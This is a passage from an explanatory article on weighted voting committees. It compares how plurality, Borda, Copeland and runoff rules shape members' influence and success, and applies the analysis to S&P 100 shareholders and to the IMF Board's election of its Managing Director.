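A designer might instead want all members to have equal influence despite their unequal weights. If every voter has less than half of the votes, Copeland makes their influence exactly equal. If one voter has more than half but less than (m − 1)/m, where m is the number of alternatives, that voter is a dictator under Copeland, plurality and a runoff, so Borda comes closest to equality. A voter with more than (m − 1)/m is a dictator under all four rules, so the choice between them makes no difference.

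More than one voting rule can give all voters equal influence, even in yes-no votes. *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules* (2026) defines a rule as fair if every voter has the same Penrose-Banzhaf or Shapley-Shubik index. One of its examples divides nine voters into three groups of three. A candidate wins with the support of at least two voters in each of at least two groups. Each voter is decisive within its group with probability 1/2, and the group is decisive with probability 1/2, so each voter's Penrose-Banzhaf index is 1/4. Simple majority rule among the nine is also fair but gives each voter a higher index, 70/256 or about 0.27. A designer who values equality still has to decide how much influence each voter should have.

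### Designing a committee to match a target

Other designers may want influence to follow a particular formula, such as making each state's influence in a federation proportional to its population or to the square root of its population. Finding a voting rule that comes as close as possible to such a target is the *inverse problem* of voting power. It reverses the ordinary problem of calculating each voter's influence from the weights.

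Most research on this problem concerns yes-no votes. Kurz (2014), in *The inverse problem for power distributions in committees*, describes three approaches:

- Heuristics usually improve a solution step by step. They are fast and tend to give good results, but cannot show how far a result is from the best possible one.
- Complete enumeration finds the best solution but only works for a few voters, because the number of possible rules grows faster than exponentially.
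- Integer linear programming also finds the best solution, and provides upper and lower bounds on the smallest possible error while the calculation is still running.

The third approach led to an algorithm that *On the inverse power index problem* (2012) presents as the first exact method other than enumerating all weighted games. No method is likely to be fast in every case, since Diakonikolas and Pavlou prove in *On the Complexity of the Inverse Semivalue Problem for Weighted Voting Games* (2018) that the problem is computationally intractable for a broad family of indices, including Penrose-Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik.

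Some target distributions of power cannot be approximated closely, however much computing time is available. Suppose one voter should have 75% of the power, another 25%, and everyone else nothing. With two voters, a yes-no rule can only produce a dictator or two equal voters, and both are at a distance of 0.5 from the target. Kurz proves that the distance is at least 1/8 for any number of voters. The proof uses a sharper version of a result by Noga Alon and Paul Edelman, who showed that if a few voters have nearly all the Penrose-Banzhaf power, its distribution must be close to one that those few could have on their own. For up to eleven voters, calculations show that the distance is at least 0.378.

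Such a target can be easier to approach when voters choose between several alternatives. In a Borda committee where two voters with 3 and 2 votes choose from three alternatives, their influence is 11/12 and 5/12, or shares of 68.75% and 31.25%. The distance from the target is 0.125, less than a third of the smallest distance that any yes-no rule with up to eleven voters can achieve.

The number of equivalence classes limits what a designer can achieve by adjusting weights, so Borda again has an advantage. Suppose three states have 16, 9 and 4 million inhabitants, and influence should be proportional to the square roots, 4, 3 and 2, which gives target shares of 44.4%, 33.3% and 22.2%. Under plurality, at least two of the three voters always have equal influence, so the absolute differences from the target shares add up to at least 11.1 percentage points whatever the weights. Under Borda, weights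 of (46,34,20) give shares of 45.3%, 33.3% and 21.4%, and the differences add up to only 1.7 points.

With three voters and three alternatives, there are few enough classes to solve the inverse problem by calculating the influence values for each class and choosing the class whose values are closest to the target. This becomes impractical as the committee grows, because the number of Borda classes rises very quickly.

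### Beyond three voters

The general recommendations apply only to committees with three voters and three or four alternatives. With more voters, knowing who has the most votes is not enough to predict influence under plurality or a runoff, because different groups of smaller voters may be able to outvote the largest. Kurz and colleagues find that plurality also favours the largest member of the International Monetary Fund's 24-member board if preferences are independent, but this result may not hold for other large committees.

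The maps also assume that everyone votes sincerely. "Best" means the best of the study's five rules, which are plurality, Borda, Copeland and the two runoff rules. The two runoff rules always agree when there are three voters, so the maps compare only four distinct rules. Another scoring rule might give a particular voter more influence than any of these, or match the weights more closely than Borda does.

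## Success: how often a voter gets what it wants

*Success* measures how well outcomes match a voter's preferences, whether or not the voter caused them. Influence lets a voter change the winner, but most voters presumably care more about who wins. A person with no votes has no influence, but if a committee chooses one of three alternatives, and all rankings are equally likely and independent, that person's favourite still wins a third of the time. If the person always agreed with a dictator, the favourite would win every time.

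Research on voting has concentrated on influence. Hörner and colleagues quote an earlier study, which reports that practitioners often ask why decisiveness gets so much attention when success seems to matter more to voters. One answer is that in yes-no votes, under the usual assumptions, a voter's influence determines its success.

### The formula for yes-no votes

Suppose that all voters choose yes or no independently and with equal probability. Voter i is decisive with probability PB_i, its Penrose-Banzhaf index, and then always gets the outcome it votes for. Otherwise the outcome does not depend on its vote and matches it half of the time. The voter's success is therefore

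PB_i + (1 − PB_i)/2 = 1/2 + PB_i/2.

For each of the shareholders with 6, 5 and 2 million votes, the index is 1/2 and success is 3/4. A direct count also gives a success of 3/4, since a shareholder loses only when the other two both vote against it, which happens a quarter of the time. Napel concludes that a voter's power and its expected success are "almost the same thing" under these assumptions.

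The formula fails if voters tend to agree. Under the impartial anonymous culture, where every number of yes votes is equally likely, each of three equal voters has a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/3. The formula would then give a success of 2/3, but the actual success is 5/6, because a voter is alone against the other two with probability 1/6.

The gap between success and decisiveness grows with the size of the committee. Kirsch (2017), in *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems*, derives both for simple majority rule with equal votes. With 101 independent voters, each is decisive about 8% of the time and successful 54% of the time. Under the impartial anonymous culture, each is decisive 1% of the time and successful 75% of the time. As the committee grows, success approaches 1/2 for independent voters and 3/4 under the impartial anonymous culture.

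The limit of 3/4 comes from the voters' shared tendency to vote yes. If each votes yes with the same probability p, the majority in a large committee almost always votes yes when p is above 1/2 and no when it is below. A voter is then on the winning side with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. This probability averages 3/4 over all values of p. Most of a voter's success in such a committee comes from having views similar to those of the other voters.

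### Two measures for several alternatives

With more than two alternatives, one has to decide how to count a second choice. Hörner and colleagues define two measures:

- The *top choice index* (TCI) is the probability that the voter's first choice wins.
- The *average rank index* (ARI) also gives credit for lower choices. At each profile, one counts the alternatives that the voter ranks below the winner and divides by m − 1. The index is the expected value of this number.

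With three alternatives, the average rank index counts a first choice as 1, a second choice as 1/2 and a last choice as 0. Both this index and the top choice index equal 1 for a dictator. Under impartial culture with m alternatives, a null voter has a top choice index of 1/m and an average rank index of 1/2. With two alternatives, both indices match an index that the political scientist Douglas Rae introduced for yes-no votes in 1969.

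For three alternatives, the two indices determine the probabilities that a voter's first, second and last choices win. The second choice wins with probability 2(ARI − TCI), and the last choice with probability 1 + TCI − 2·ARI. Anyone who counts a second choice as more or less than half a success can use these probabilities to calculate a different measure.

Breaking ties alphabetically can change a voter's measured influence, but it does not affect either success index. Hörner and colleagues prove that drawing lots would give the same values, as long as relabelling the alternatives does not change the probability of a profile. If the alphabetical rule helps a voter when a and b tie at one profile, it hurts the voter equally at the profile with a and b exchanged. The result does not cover a chair's casting vote, which depends on the chair's preferences.

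### Plurality with weights (6,5,3)

Under plurality with three alternatives, voter 1's favourite loses only if voters 2 and 3 name the same rival, which happens in two of nine cases. Voter 1's top choice index is therefore 7/9, or about 0.78.

Voter 2's favourite wins whenever voter 1 also names it, which has probability 1/3. If voter 1 names something else, voter 2 needs the support of voter 3, which again has probability 1/3. The total is

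1/3 + 2/3 · 1/3 = 5/9,

or about 0.56. The same calculation applies to voter 3.

When a voter's favourite loses, its second and last choices are equally likely to win, because plurality counts only first choices. The winner then counts as 1/4 of a success on average, so the average rank index is 7/9 + 2/9 · 1/4 = 5/6 for voter 1 and 5/9 + 4/9 · 1/4 = 2/3 for each of the others.

With m alternatives, the top choice index is 1 − (m − 1)/m² for voter 1 and (2m − 1)/m² for voters 2 and 3. Both formulas give 3/4 for two alternatives. With five alternatives, voter 1's favourite wins 84% of the time, while voter 2's and voter 3's favourites each win only 36% of the time. The favourite of a person with no votes would still win 20% of the time.

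### Why influence does not determine success

The yes-no formula for success, extended to m alternatives as 1/m + (1 − 1/m) · influence, is not always correct. It gives the right values for a null voter (1/m) and a dictator (1). It is also right for voter 1 in the plurality committee with weights (6,5,3), whose influence with three alternatives is 2/3 and whose success is 1/3 + 2/3 · 2/3 = 7/9. For voter 2, whose influence is 4/9, the formula gives 0.63, but the true value is 0.56.

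The formula works for voter 1 because it always has either a dictator's control or none, depending on whether the other two agree. Voter 2 can also have partial control. If voters 1 and 3 name different alternatives, voter 2 can make either of them win, but not the third. It then has two thirds of a dictator's influence, and its favourite wins with probability 2/3. A voter that was a dictator two thirds of the time and a null voter otherwise would have the same average influence, but its favourite would win with probability 2/3 + 1/3 · 1/3 = 7/9. Partial control does not exist in a yes-no vote, where a voter either decides the outcome or does not.

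Changing the voting rule can increase a voter's influence without making its favourite win more often. In this committee, voter 3 has an influence of 0.44 under plurality and 0.50 under a runoff, but its top choice index is 5/9 under both. The extra influence helps voter 3 when all three voters have different favourites. Plurality then elects voter 1's favourite, whereas a runoff lets voter 3 choose between the favourites of voters 1 and 2. This raises voter 3's average rank index from 0.67 to 0.72.

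A voter can have more influence under one rule but more success under another. Voter 1 has slightly more influence under Borda (0.68) than under plurality (0.67). But if its ranking is fixed at abc, a wins under Borda in 24 of the 36 combinations of the other two voters' rankings, so voter 1's top choice index is 0.67, compared with 0.78 under plurality. For example, if the others submit bca and cba, a wins under plurality with 6 votes, but b wins under Borda by 19 points to 12. Voter 1's average rank index is also lower under Borda, 0.81 compared with 0.83 under plurality.

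### Large and small voters

Hörner and colleagues calculate both indices for three shareholders who hold 45%, 35% and 20% of the votes and choose between three alternatives. The values below assume an impartial culture. They also apply, except under Borda, to (6,5,3) and to any other committee with three different weights in which no voter has half of the votes.

| Rule | Top choice index | Average rank index |
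|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.78, 0.56, 0.56 | 0.83, 0.67, 0.67 |
| Runoff | 0.67, 0.67, 0.56 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.72 |
| Copeland | 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |
| Borda | 0.68, 0.60, 0.51 | 0.82, 0.75, 0.66 |

The largest shareholder does best under plurality and the smallest does best under Copeland, whichever index they use. The second shareholder's favourite wins most often under a runoff. On average rank, this shareholder does equally well under a runoff, Copeland and Borda. Under the impartial anonymous culture, Borda is slightly better for it than the other two. Under that culture, the largest shareholder's average rank index is the same under Borda as under plurality.

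The second shareholder would do better under a lottery than under plurality. If the committee drew one share at random and let its owner decide, the second shareholder would decide with probability 0.35 and would otherwise have a one in three chance of getting its favourite, which gives a top choice index of 0.57.

Whether buying votes increases success also depends on the rule. If the third shareholder sells a 10% stake to the second, the three hold 45%, 45% and 10%, as in the early Apple. The second shareholder's average rank index rises from 0.67 to 0.75 under plurality and from 0.75 to 0.79 under Borda, but stays the same under Copeland and a runoff. Selling a 9% stake instead would affect decisions only under Borda.

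### Equal votes and the best rule

Hörner and colleagues prove that when all voters have the same number of votes, plurality maximises every voter's top choice index and Borda maximises every voter's average rank index among all anonymous rules. This holds for any number of voters and alternatives. The only requirement for preferences is that they follow the same pattern for all voters, as they do under both the impartial culture and the impartial anonymous culture.

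The proof uses the fact that voters with equal votes have equal success, so a rule that maximises their total success also maximises each voter's. At every profile, plurality elects the alternative that the most voters rank first, so no rule can give more voters their first choice, either at a single profile or on average. Borda likewise elects the alternative with the best average rank. By the same argument, antiplurality is best for voters who only want to avoid their last choice. Rae conjectured, and Michael Taylor proved in 1969, that simple majority rule maximises success in yes-no votes among rules that treat voters alike. The result here extends that theorem to more than two alternatives.

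With unequal weights, the argument still works for the total if one counts shares instead of shareholders. In the company with holdings of 45%, 35% and 20%, the owner of a randomly chosen share gets its first choice with probability 0.66 under plurality, 0.64 under a runoff, 0.63 under Copeland and 0.62 under Borda. The average rank index, weighted in the same way, is highest under Borda, at 0.76. A founder who does not know who will later own the company could use these totals to choose a rule.

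For an individual voter, however, even a tiny departure from equal weights can change the best rule. Hörner and colleagues vary voter 1's share while the other two voters divide the rest equally. The table lists the rules that maximise voter 1's top choice index under the impartial anonymous culture:

| Voter 1's share of the votes | Best rules for voter 1 |
|---|---|
| none | plurality, runoff |
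| less than 1/3 | Copeland |
| exactly 1/3 | plurality, runoff, Copeland |
| more than 1/3, up to 3/7 | plurality |
| between 3/7 and 1/2 | plurality, Borda |
| exactly 1/2 | plurality |
| more than 1/2, up to 2/3 | plurality, runoff, Copeland |
| more than 2/3 | all four |

The first row would be different under impartial culture, where a voter without votes has the same success under every rule. If preferences are similar, a voter without votes benefits from a rule that often satisfies the others.

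### The largest shareholders of 92 companies

Because the best rule varies so much when there are three voters, Hörner and colleagues expected the theorem for equal votes to be of little use to real shareholders. To check, they examined the companies in the S&P 100, an index of large US corporations, using ownership data from January 2022. They excluded companies whose shares carry different voting rights, which left 92.

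On average, the largest shareholder held 10.8% of the votes, the second 7.2%, the third 5.4% and the tenth 1.1%. The ten largest together held 37.7%. Hörner and colleagues calculated both success indices for each of these ten shareholders under plurality, plurality runoff, Copeland and Borda, with three alternatives.

The calculation treats the remaining shares as belonging to a very large number of tiny shareholders. Under impartial culture, their votes divide equally among the six possible rankings and so favour no alternative. This leaves only the 6¹⁰ profiles of the ten large shareholders to go through, about 60 million per company. The comparison under impartial culture excludes Oracle, T-Mobile US and Walmart because the largest shareholder at each is effectively a dictator under all four rules, despite having less than half of the votes.

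Under the impartial anonymous culture, the small shareholders' preferences resemble those of the large ones and no longer cancel out. For this case, Hörner and colleagues simulated 350,000 rounds. In each round, they drew six proportions at random, one for each ranking. They then assigned each large shareholder a ranking at random, using these proportions as probabilities, and divided the remaining votes in the same proportions.

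The following table gives the number of companies, out of 89, in which each rule is best for a particular shareholder under impartial culture:

| Goal and rule | Largest | Second | Third | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top choice: plurality | 89 | 50 | 60 | 58 |
| Top choice: runoff | 0 | 29 | 3 | 20 |
| Top choice: Copeland | 0 | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Top choice: Borda | 0 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Average rank: Borda | 76 | 85 | 56 | 70 |
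| Average rank: Copeland | 2 | 4 | 33 | 13 |
| Average rank: plurality | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average rank: runoff | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Most shareholders, large or small, should choose plurality if they want their favourite to win and Borda if they care about average rank. The exceptions resemble the pattern for three voters. Plurality gives the best average rank only to some of the largest shareholders, a runoff helps many of the second-largest get their first choice, and Copeland is most useful to the third-largest.

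The exceptions almost disappear under the impartial anonymous culture, where Borda maximises the average rank index for 915 of the 920 shareholders and plurality maximises the top choice index for 892. Each of the five exceptions to Borda is the largest shareholder in its company and has at least 20% of the votes.

This agreement is an empirical finding about 92 companies with similar ownership structures, not a theorem. In most of them, even the largest shareholder is far from holding a majority. The results for three voters are a better guide to a joint venture or a family firm with a few large owners.

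Choosing the best rule raises success by only about 1% to 3% on average, but owning more shares doesn't always help much more. In most cases, the tenth-largest shareholder would gain more from replacing the worst rule with the best than from having the seventh-largest shareholder's holding, which is more than 50% larger. At Apple, switching from plurality to Borda would raise the tenth-largest shareholder's average rank index from 0.6497 to 0.6619. The fifth-largest shareholder, with three times as many shares, has an index of 0.6616 under plurality. Buying enough shares to match the fifth-largest holding would have cost about $38 billion.

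These averages include many profiles on which shareholders largely agree and the rule makes no difference. Hörner and colleagues note that the gap between rules is larger if shareholders vote only when they disagree. But they acknowledge that most formal shareholder votes are yes-no decisions with little dissent, because a few people have already narrowed the options in private. Their results apply to such companies only if that earlier stage works somewhat like one of the four rules.

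### How closely success follows votes

Shareholders who pay for more votes may expect their success to rise accordingly. Hörner and colleagues measure this by the correlation between vote shares and success, which is 1 when success rises linearly with vote share. For shareholders with 45%, 35% and 20% of the votes, the correlation between votes and the average rank index is 0.9992 under Borda, 0.92 under a runoff and 0.80 under plurality. Under Copeland, all three shareholders are equally successful. Borda also has the highest correlation for most other distributions of votes among three voters, and for the large shareholders in the S&P 100.

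Success need not be proportional to votes, even when the correlation between them is near 1. Under Borda, the shareholder with 45% has more than twice as many votes as the one with 20%, but its average rank index is only about a quarter higher (0.82 compared with 0.66). This is partly because even a person without votes has an index of 0.5.

### Can yes-no indices predict success?

Hörner and colleagues also tested whether the older indices for yes-no votes can predict success with three alternatives. They calculated the Penrose-Banzhaf index of each of the ten largest shareholders under simple majority rule and fitted a straight line to the relationship between this index and success, with a separate adjustment for each voting rule. For impartial culture, the results are:

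- average rank index under Borda ≈ 0.508 + 0.495 · PB
- top choice index under plurality ≈ 0.336 + 0.617 · PB

The first equation is almost the same as the formula for yes-no votes, 1/2 + PB/2. The second is close to 1/3 + (2/3) · PB, which would give a null voter a success of 1/3 and a dictator a success of 1. Under the other rules, success is 0.0065 to 0.0126 lower. Together, the yes-no index and the adjustments for the rules account for about 99% of the variation in success. For the impartial anonymous culture, with the Shapley-Shubik index replacing Penrose-Banzhaf, they account for 86% to 88%.

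Hörner and colleagues see this as support for the many earlier studies that applied yes-no indices to institutions where members sometimes choose from several options. The finding is compatible with Kurz and colleagues' earlier warning that these indices can be "highly misleading" for more than two alternatives. That warning was about influence in a committee of three, while the new finding is about success among ten shareholders of very different sizes.

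The approximation is inaccurate with three voters. The shareholders with 45%, 35% and 20% all have a Penrose-Banzhaf index of 1/2, so the first equation predicts an average rank index of about 0.76 for each under Borda. The actual values are 0.82, 0.75 and 0.66. The second equation predicts a top choice index of 0.64 for each under plurality, but the actual values are 0.78, 0.56 and 0.56. A yes-no index is the same for all voters who are equally powerful in yes-no votes, even if their success differs under other rules. With ten shareholders whose holdings range from about 11% to 1%, the index already differs between large and small holders.

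The close fit is also less surprising because both the yes-no index and success depend on the number of votes, and holdings differ so much within each company that any reasonable measure of size should predict success fairly well. In their 2024 draft, Hörner and colleagues wrote that voting power strongly drives success. In the 2025 version, they wrote more cautiously that a close relationship is to be expected, since voting rights underlie both.

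The older yes-no indices are therefore good enough for someone who only wants to know which shareholders of a large company are likely to be more successful, and they are much easier to calculate. A calculation for one company takes about 0.1 seconds with two alternatives and two hours with three. But a yes-no index is the same under plurality, runoff, Copeland and Borda, so it cannot help anyone choose between these rules. The equations' adjustments for each rule come from the full calculation with three alternatives.

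The influence index for several alternatives varies with the rule, but it does not replace a measure of success. The 2024 draft reports that using power measures for several alternatives instead of the yes-no index makes the remaining differences between rules smaller, though still statistically significant. The 2025 version omits that the differences remain significant and reports only that such measures already capture part of the rules' effect.

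## The election of the IMF's Managing Director

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has a formal procedure for a weighted vote on three candidates, whereas most shareholder votes are yes-no decisions. The IMF lends to countries in financial difficulty and monitors the international monetary system. Its Executive Board runs its daily business and chooses the Managing Director, who chairs the Board and heads the staff. Kurz, Mayer and Napel examined this election in three papers. In the first they measured how often the winner changes with the weights or the rule, in the second how much influence each Board member has, and in the third how well the result matches each member's preferences.

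### The procedure

A country's votes depend mainly on its quota, its financial contribution to the IMF. As Mayer and Napel explain in *Weighted voting on the IMF Managing Director* (2020), each country has one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (the IMF's unit of account) of its quota, plus an equal share of the "basic votes", which make up 5.502% of the total. At the time of their study, the United States had about 16.5% of all votes and Tuvalu, the smallest member, had 0.03%.

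Countries vote through the Board's directors, who numbered 24 in 2018. The United States, Japan, China, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia each had their own director, and the remaining 182 countries formed 17 groups with one director each. A director casts all of a group's votes as one bloc, so the Board is a weighted committee with 24 voters. Their vote shares ranged from 16.47% for the United States to 1.59% for the group that includes Argentina.

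Every Managing Director so far has been a European whom governments settled on in informal talks with the United States. Emerging economies had long objected to this practice, and in January 2016 the IMF affirmed a more open procedure. Directors and member countries' governors, who are usually finance ministers or central bankers, can nominate candidates. If there are more than three, the Board draws up a shortlist of three, taking account of the weighted support for each. It then tries to choose one by consensus but may also elect one by "a majority of the votes cast".

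A quota reform took effect at the same time. China's share of the votes rose from 3.80% to 6.07%, while the United States' share fell only from 16.72% to 16.47%.

### What "a majority" means with three candidates

With two candidates, one has a majority unless there is an exact tie, but with three there may be no majority. In Mayer and Napel's example, directors with 40.43% of the votes rank candidate b first, those with 30.66% rank c first, and those with 28.91% rank a first. Mayer and Napel asked the IMF how the Board would decide in such a case but did not get a conclusive answer.

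Kurz and colleagues consider three rules compatible with the wording. The Board could use plurality, since British English sometimes calls a plurality a "relative majority". It could also hold a runoff between the two leading candidates, or compare the candidates in pairs, as under Copeland's rule. They add that the Board might even use a scoring rule such as Borda to draw up the shortlist.

Each of the three rules can elect a different candidate from the same first choices. Suppose that the directors who share a favourite also agree on the rest of the ranking:

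| Share of the votes | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40.43% | b, a, c |
| 30.66% | c, a, b |
| 28.91% | a, c, b |

Candidate b wins under plurality. In a runoff, a drops out and c beats b by 59.57% to 40.43%. Candidate a wins under Copeland, beating b by 59.57% to 40.43% and c by 69.34% to 30.66%.

Plurality is the hardest of the three rules to reconcile with the IMF's wording, because b wins although most votes go to other candidates. The winner of a runoff has a majority in the final ballot, and a Condorcet winner has a majority against each rival. Plurality's poor fit matters because the largest differences in the studies are between plurality and the other two rules.

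### How often the winner changes

All three papers assume sincere voting, and their main results assume an impartial culture. With 24 directors and three candidates, there are 6²⁴ (more than 4.7 quintillion) preference profiles.

In *Weighted Committee Games*, Kurz and colleagues compare the winners at these profiles. Replacing the old voting weights with the new ones changes the winner at about 5% of them, while using Copeland instead of plurality changes it at almost 15%. The choice of voting rule, which is left unspecified, is therefore about three times as likely to affect the result as the change in weights, which took years to negotiate.

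### The influence of the 24 directors

To find out who gains from each rule, Kurz and colleagues simulated the election and calculated each director's influence, on the scale where a dictator scores 1. They used the weights from before and after the reform but kept the groups of countries as they were in December 2018, so that any difference comes from the votes alone. The table gives some of their results:

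| Director for | Vote share before and after (%) | Plurality, before | Plurality, after | Copeland, after | Runoff, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.72, 16.47 | 0.713 | 0.703 | 0.679 | 0.665 |
| Japan | 6.22, 6.13 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.216 | 0.223 |
| China | 3.80, 6.07 | 0.122 | 0.197 | 0.214 | 0.221 |
| Germany | 5.80, 5.31 | 0.185 | 0.172 | 0.188 | 0.195 |
| Brazil's group | 2.61, 3.06 | 0.084 | 0.099 | 0.110 | 0.115 |
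| Saudi Arabia | 2.80, 2.01 | 0.090 | 0.065 | 0.072 | 0.077 |

The United States has the most influence under plurality, less under Copeland, and the least with a runoff. For each of the other 23 directors, the order is the reverse.

A rough calculation shows why plurality suits the largest bloc. Under plurality, a director whose favourite is c does not affect the gap between a and b. If the other 23 directors choose independently, the gap between any two candidates has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, less than the 16.47 points that the United States can add to one side. In a pairwise vote between a and b, directors whose favourite is c also take a side. This raises the standard deviation to about 18 points, so the United States can reverse the result less often.

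The United States' influence is also more than proportional to its votes. It has 2.7 times as many votes as Japan, but 3.5 times as much influence under plurality and 3.0 times as much with a runoff.

The reform increased China's influence by more than half under every rule. The groups led by Brazil and Russia gained about 18% and 12%. But some emerging economies lost influence. Saudi Arabia lost about 27%, more than any other director, and South Africa's group lost about 8%. The influence of the United States hardly changed.

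The choice of rule makes a larger difference than the reform did for 20 of the 24 directors. The reform mattered more for the other four, who represent China, Saudi Arabia, Brazil's group and the Netherlands' group. But this comparison includes plurality. If the Board were choosing only between Copeland and a runoff, the simulation results imply that the rule would matter more than the reform for only six directors, those of the United States, Japan and the groups led by Italy, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. How much the rule matters for most members therefore depends on whether "a majority" can mean a plurality.

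### Who gets the preferred candidate

Mayer and Napel simulated 50 million elections to measure success. Their first measure, distance-based success, is 1 if a director's first choice wins, 1/2 if the second choice wins and 0 if the last choice wins. With three candidates, its values equal those of the average rank index. The United States scores 0.823 under plurality, 0.811 under Copeland and 0.799 with a runoff. All other directors have the most success and influence with a runoff and the least under plurality. Japan, for example, has a success score of 0.592 with a runoff, 0.590 under Copeland and 0.580 under plurality.

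For the United States, the gap between plurality and a runoff is 0.024. This is slightly more than the gap under plurality between the director with the seventh-largest share of votes (4.33%) and the director for Iran's group (2.54%).

The second measure is the probability that a director's first choice wins, and here the conflict disappears. Plurality is best for all 24 directors, although for most of them the advantage over a runoff is tiny. Combining the two measures gives the probability of each outcome:

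| Director and rule | First choice wins | Second choice wins | Last choice wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, plurality | 76.4% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| United States, runoff | 72.0% | 15.8% | 12.3% |
| United States, Copeland | 71.1% | 20.0% | 8.9% |
| Japan, plurality | 43.9% | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| Japan, runoff | 43.7% | 30.9% | 25.4% |
| Japan, Copeland | 43.0% | 32.1% | 24.9% |

Compared with a runoff, plurality raises Japan's chance of its best outcome by 0.2 percentage points, but its chance of the worst by 2.6 points. Mayer and Napel conclude that plurality increases the risk of the worst outcome for every director except that of the United States. In their figures, this exception holds only when plurality is compared with a runoff. The United States gets its last choice 11.8% of the time under plurality and 8.9% of the time under Copeland, so it too should prefer Copeland if its main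 aim is to keep out one particular candidate.

The benefit from votes is not proportional to their number. A director without votes would have a success rate of one-third. The United States exceeds this rate by 43 percentage points and Argentina's group by 2.6, a ratio of 16.5 to 1, although the United States has only about ten times as many votes.

### Directors with similar preferences

Kurz and colleagues repeated the influence calculations for the impartial anonymous culture, under which directors agree more often. Influence falls by around half for most directors. The choice of voting rule still affects most members' influence more than the reform does, and every director except that of the United States still has more influence with a runoff than with the other rules.

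The United States, which plurality favoured when preferences were independent, now has an influence of 0.365 under Copeland, 0.362 with a runoff and 0.352 under plurality. Every director therefore has less influence under plurality than under either other rule. Directors differ only in whether Copeland or a runoff gives them more influence, and for the United States the two differ by less than 0.004.

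Because somewhat similar preferences are more realistic than completely independent ones, the claim that plurality favours the United States is less secure than the claim that it disadvantages everyone else. Mayer and Napel calculated success only for independent preferences, so it is unclear whether their result for the United States would also change with similar preferences.

### Consensus, alliances and sincere voting

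The most obvious objection is that the Board rarely votes. The Bretton Woods Project (2020), which monitors the IMF and the World Bank, notes that the Board usually decides by consensus. Mayer and Napel reply that the official voting rules still influence negotiations. A director who knows that a candidate would lose a formal vote has little reason to hold out for that candidate. They also suspect that the "consensus" candidate is often the winner of a straw vote.

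This reply justifies studying the weights, because every director knows them. It is less convincing for the voting rule, since nobody can bargain from a rule that the IMF has not specified. Each side might expect the interpretation that favors it, or the directors might agree on a rule as part of the bargain.

Recent selections have not tested the rule either, because each had only one nominee, and with one candidate all three rules give the same result. Kristalina Georgieva began a five-year term as Managing Director in October 2019, after the IMF abolished an age limit that would have excluded her. Mayer and Napel note that the IMF published few details of how she was chosen. In April 2024, the Board selected her for a second term, which runs until 2029. If governments settle on a candidate before nominations close, the decisive bargaining happens at a stage that none of the three papers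 models.

Alliances could also make the choice of rule irrelevant. The directors for the G7 countries and for the groups led by the Netherlands and Sweden together had 52.1% of the votes in 2018. If these nine directors share a first choice, that candidate wins under all three rules. Such agreement would be extremely unlikely if their preferences were independent, but many of the countries are close allies.

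Members are also visibly divided. *IMFC chair says global economy resilient; delegates walk out on Russian official* (Shalal, Lawder and Strupczewski, 2026) reports that disagreement over Russia's war against Ukraine led delegates to walk out of a meeting in Bangkok in October 2026. The impartial anonymous culture cannot represent such divisions.

Kurz, Mayer and Napel deliberately leave out alliances because they want to assess the procedure, not forecast who will win. This is reasonable for judging whether the procedure is fair. But knowing the alliances would help more in predicting the next Managing Director than knowing whether the vote uses Copeland's method or a runoff.

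The assumption of sincere voting is also doubtful, especially if the Board holds several straw votes. In the example with three different winners, b leads the plurality count with 40.43%. If a first straw vote shows that a is last, the directors who support a could switch to c, whom they prefer to b. Candidate c would then win by 59.57% to 40.43%, as in a runoff. Repeated straw votes may therefore make plurality work more like a runoff, which would make the gap between the two rules smaller than in the simulations.

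### The Board and the quotas since the studies

Since 2018, the Board has grown from 24 directors to 25, and the IMF's membership has grown from 189 countries to 191. The additional director represents a third group of countries in sub-Saharan Africa, which previously had two. The three groups had 1.83%, 1.40% and 1.40% of the votes in April 2025, according to the appendices of the IMF's annual report for 2025. In 2018, the two groups had 3.09% and 1.62%.

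Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela did not take part in the 2024 election of directors, so the 25 directors together had 99.01% of the votes. Venezuela's absence is the main reason the Spanish-led group's share fell from 5.29% to 4.53%. The IMF welcomed Venezuela back at a later briefing, published by The NewsMarket, and its votes may return to the Board as well. Directors serve two-year terms, so another election was due in late 2026 and the groups may have changed again.

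These changes affect some of the simulated figures much more than others:

- The shares of the United States (16.49%), Japan (6.14%) and China (6.08%) in April 2025 were within 0.02 percentage points of those in the studies, so their values for influence and success should still be close.
- The values for the African groups and for Spain's group are out of date. Judging by directors of similar size in the simulation, South Africa's group now has an influence of about 0.06 under plurality, instead of 0.10.
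- The 5% of profiles at which the winner changes and the count of 20 out of 24 directors compare the weights before and after the 2016 reform. They remain valid for that comparison but do not measure the effect of any later change.

The next increase in quotas will have little effect on these results, because the 16th General Review of Quotas raises every member's quota by 50%, which leaves the vote shares almost unchanged. The increase was not yet in force in April 2026, when the IMF's steering committee called for the outstanding national approvals "with no further delay" (IMF, 2026). In October, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the IMF had sufficient resources, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

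Larger shifts in voting weights would have to come from a later review, and the United States can block them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*, changes to quotas are among the major decisions that require 85% of the votes, and the United States has more than 15%. This supports Mayer and Napel's argument that members who want more say should pay attention to the voting rule as well as quotas.

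In April 2026, the IMF's steering committee endorsed principles for future reforms, including that quota shares should better reflect countries' positions in the world economy, but that no single review should change them excessively. The principles also state that the selection of the Managing Director should be "open, inclusive, merit-based, and transparent". The 2016 procedure was already meant to be open, merit-based and transparent, but it did not settle what "a majority" meant.

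## Strategic voting, and when extra votes do harm

The studies of influence and success assume that all voters submit their true rankings, but some voters can do better by submitting false ones. In the hiring committee with weights (6,5,3), the three groups' true rankings are adecb, bcdea and cedba. Under plurality, a wins with 6 votes to 5 for b and 3 for c. If group 3 votes for b instead of c, b wins by 8 to 6, and group 3 gets its fourth choice instead of its fifth. Group 2 can gain more by voting for c, its second choice, which then wins by 8 to 6 instead of a, its fifth.

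A voter *manipulates* when it gets a winner it prefers by submitting a ranking other than its true one. At this profile, the opportunities depend on the rule:

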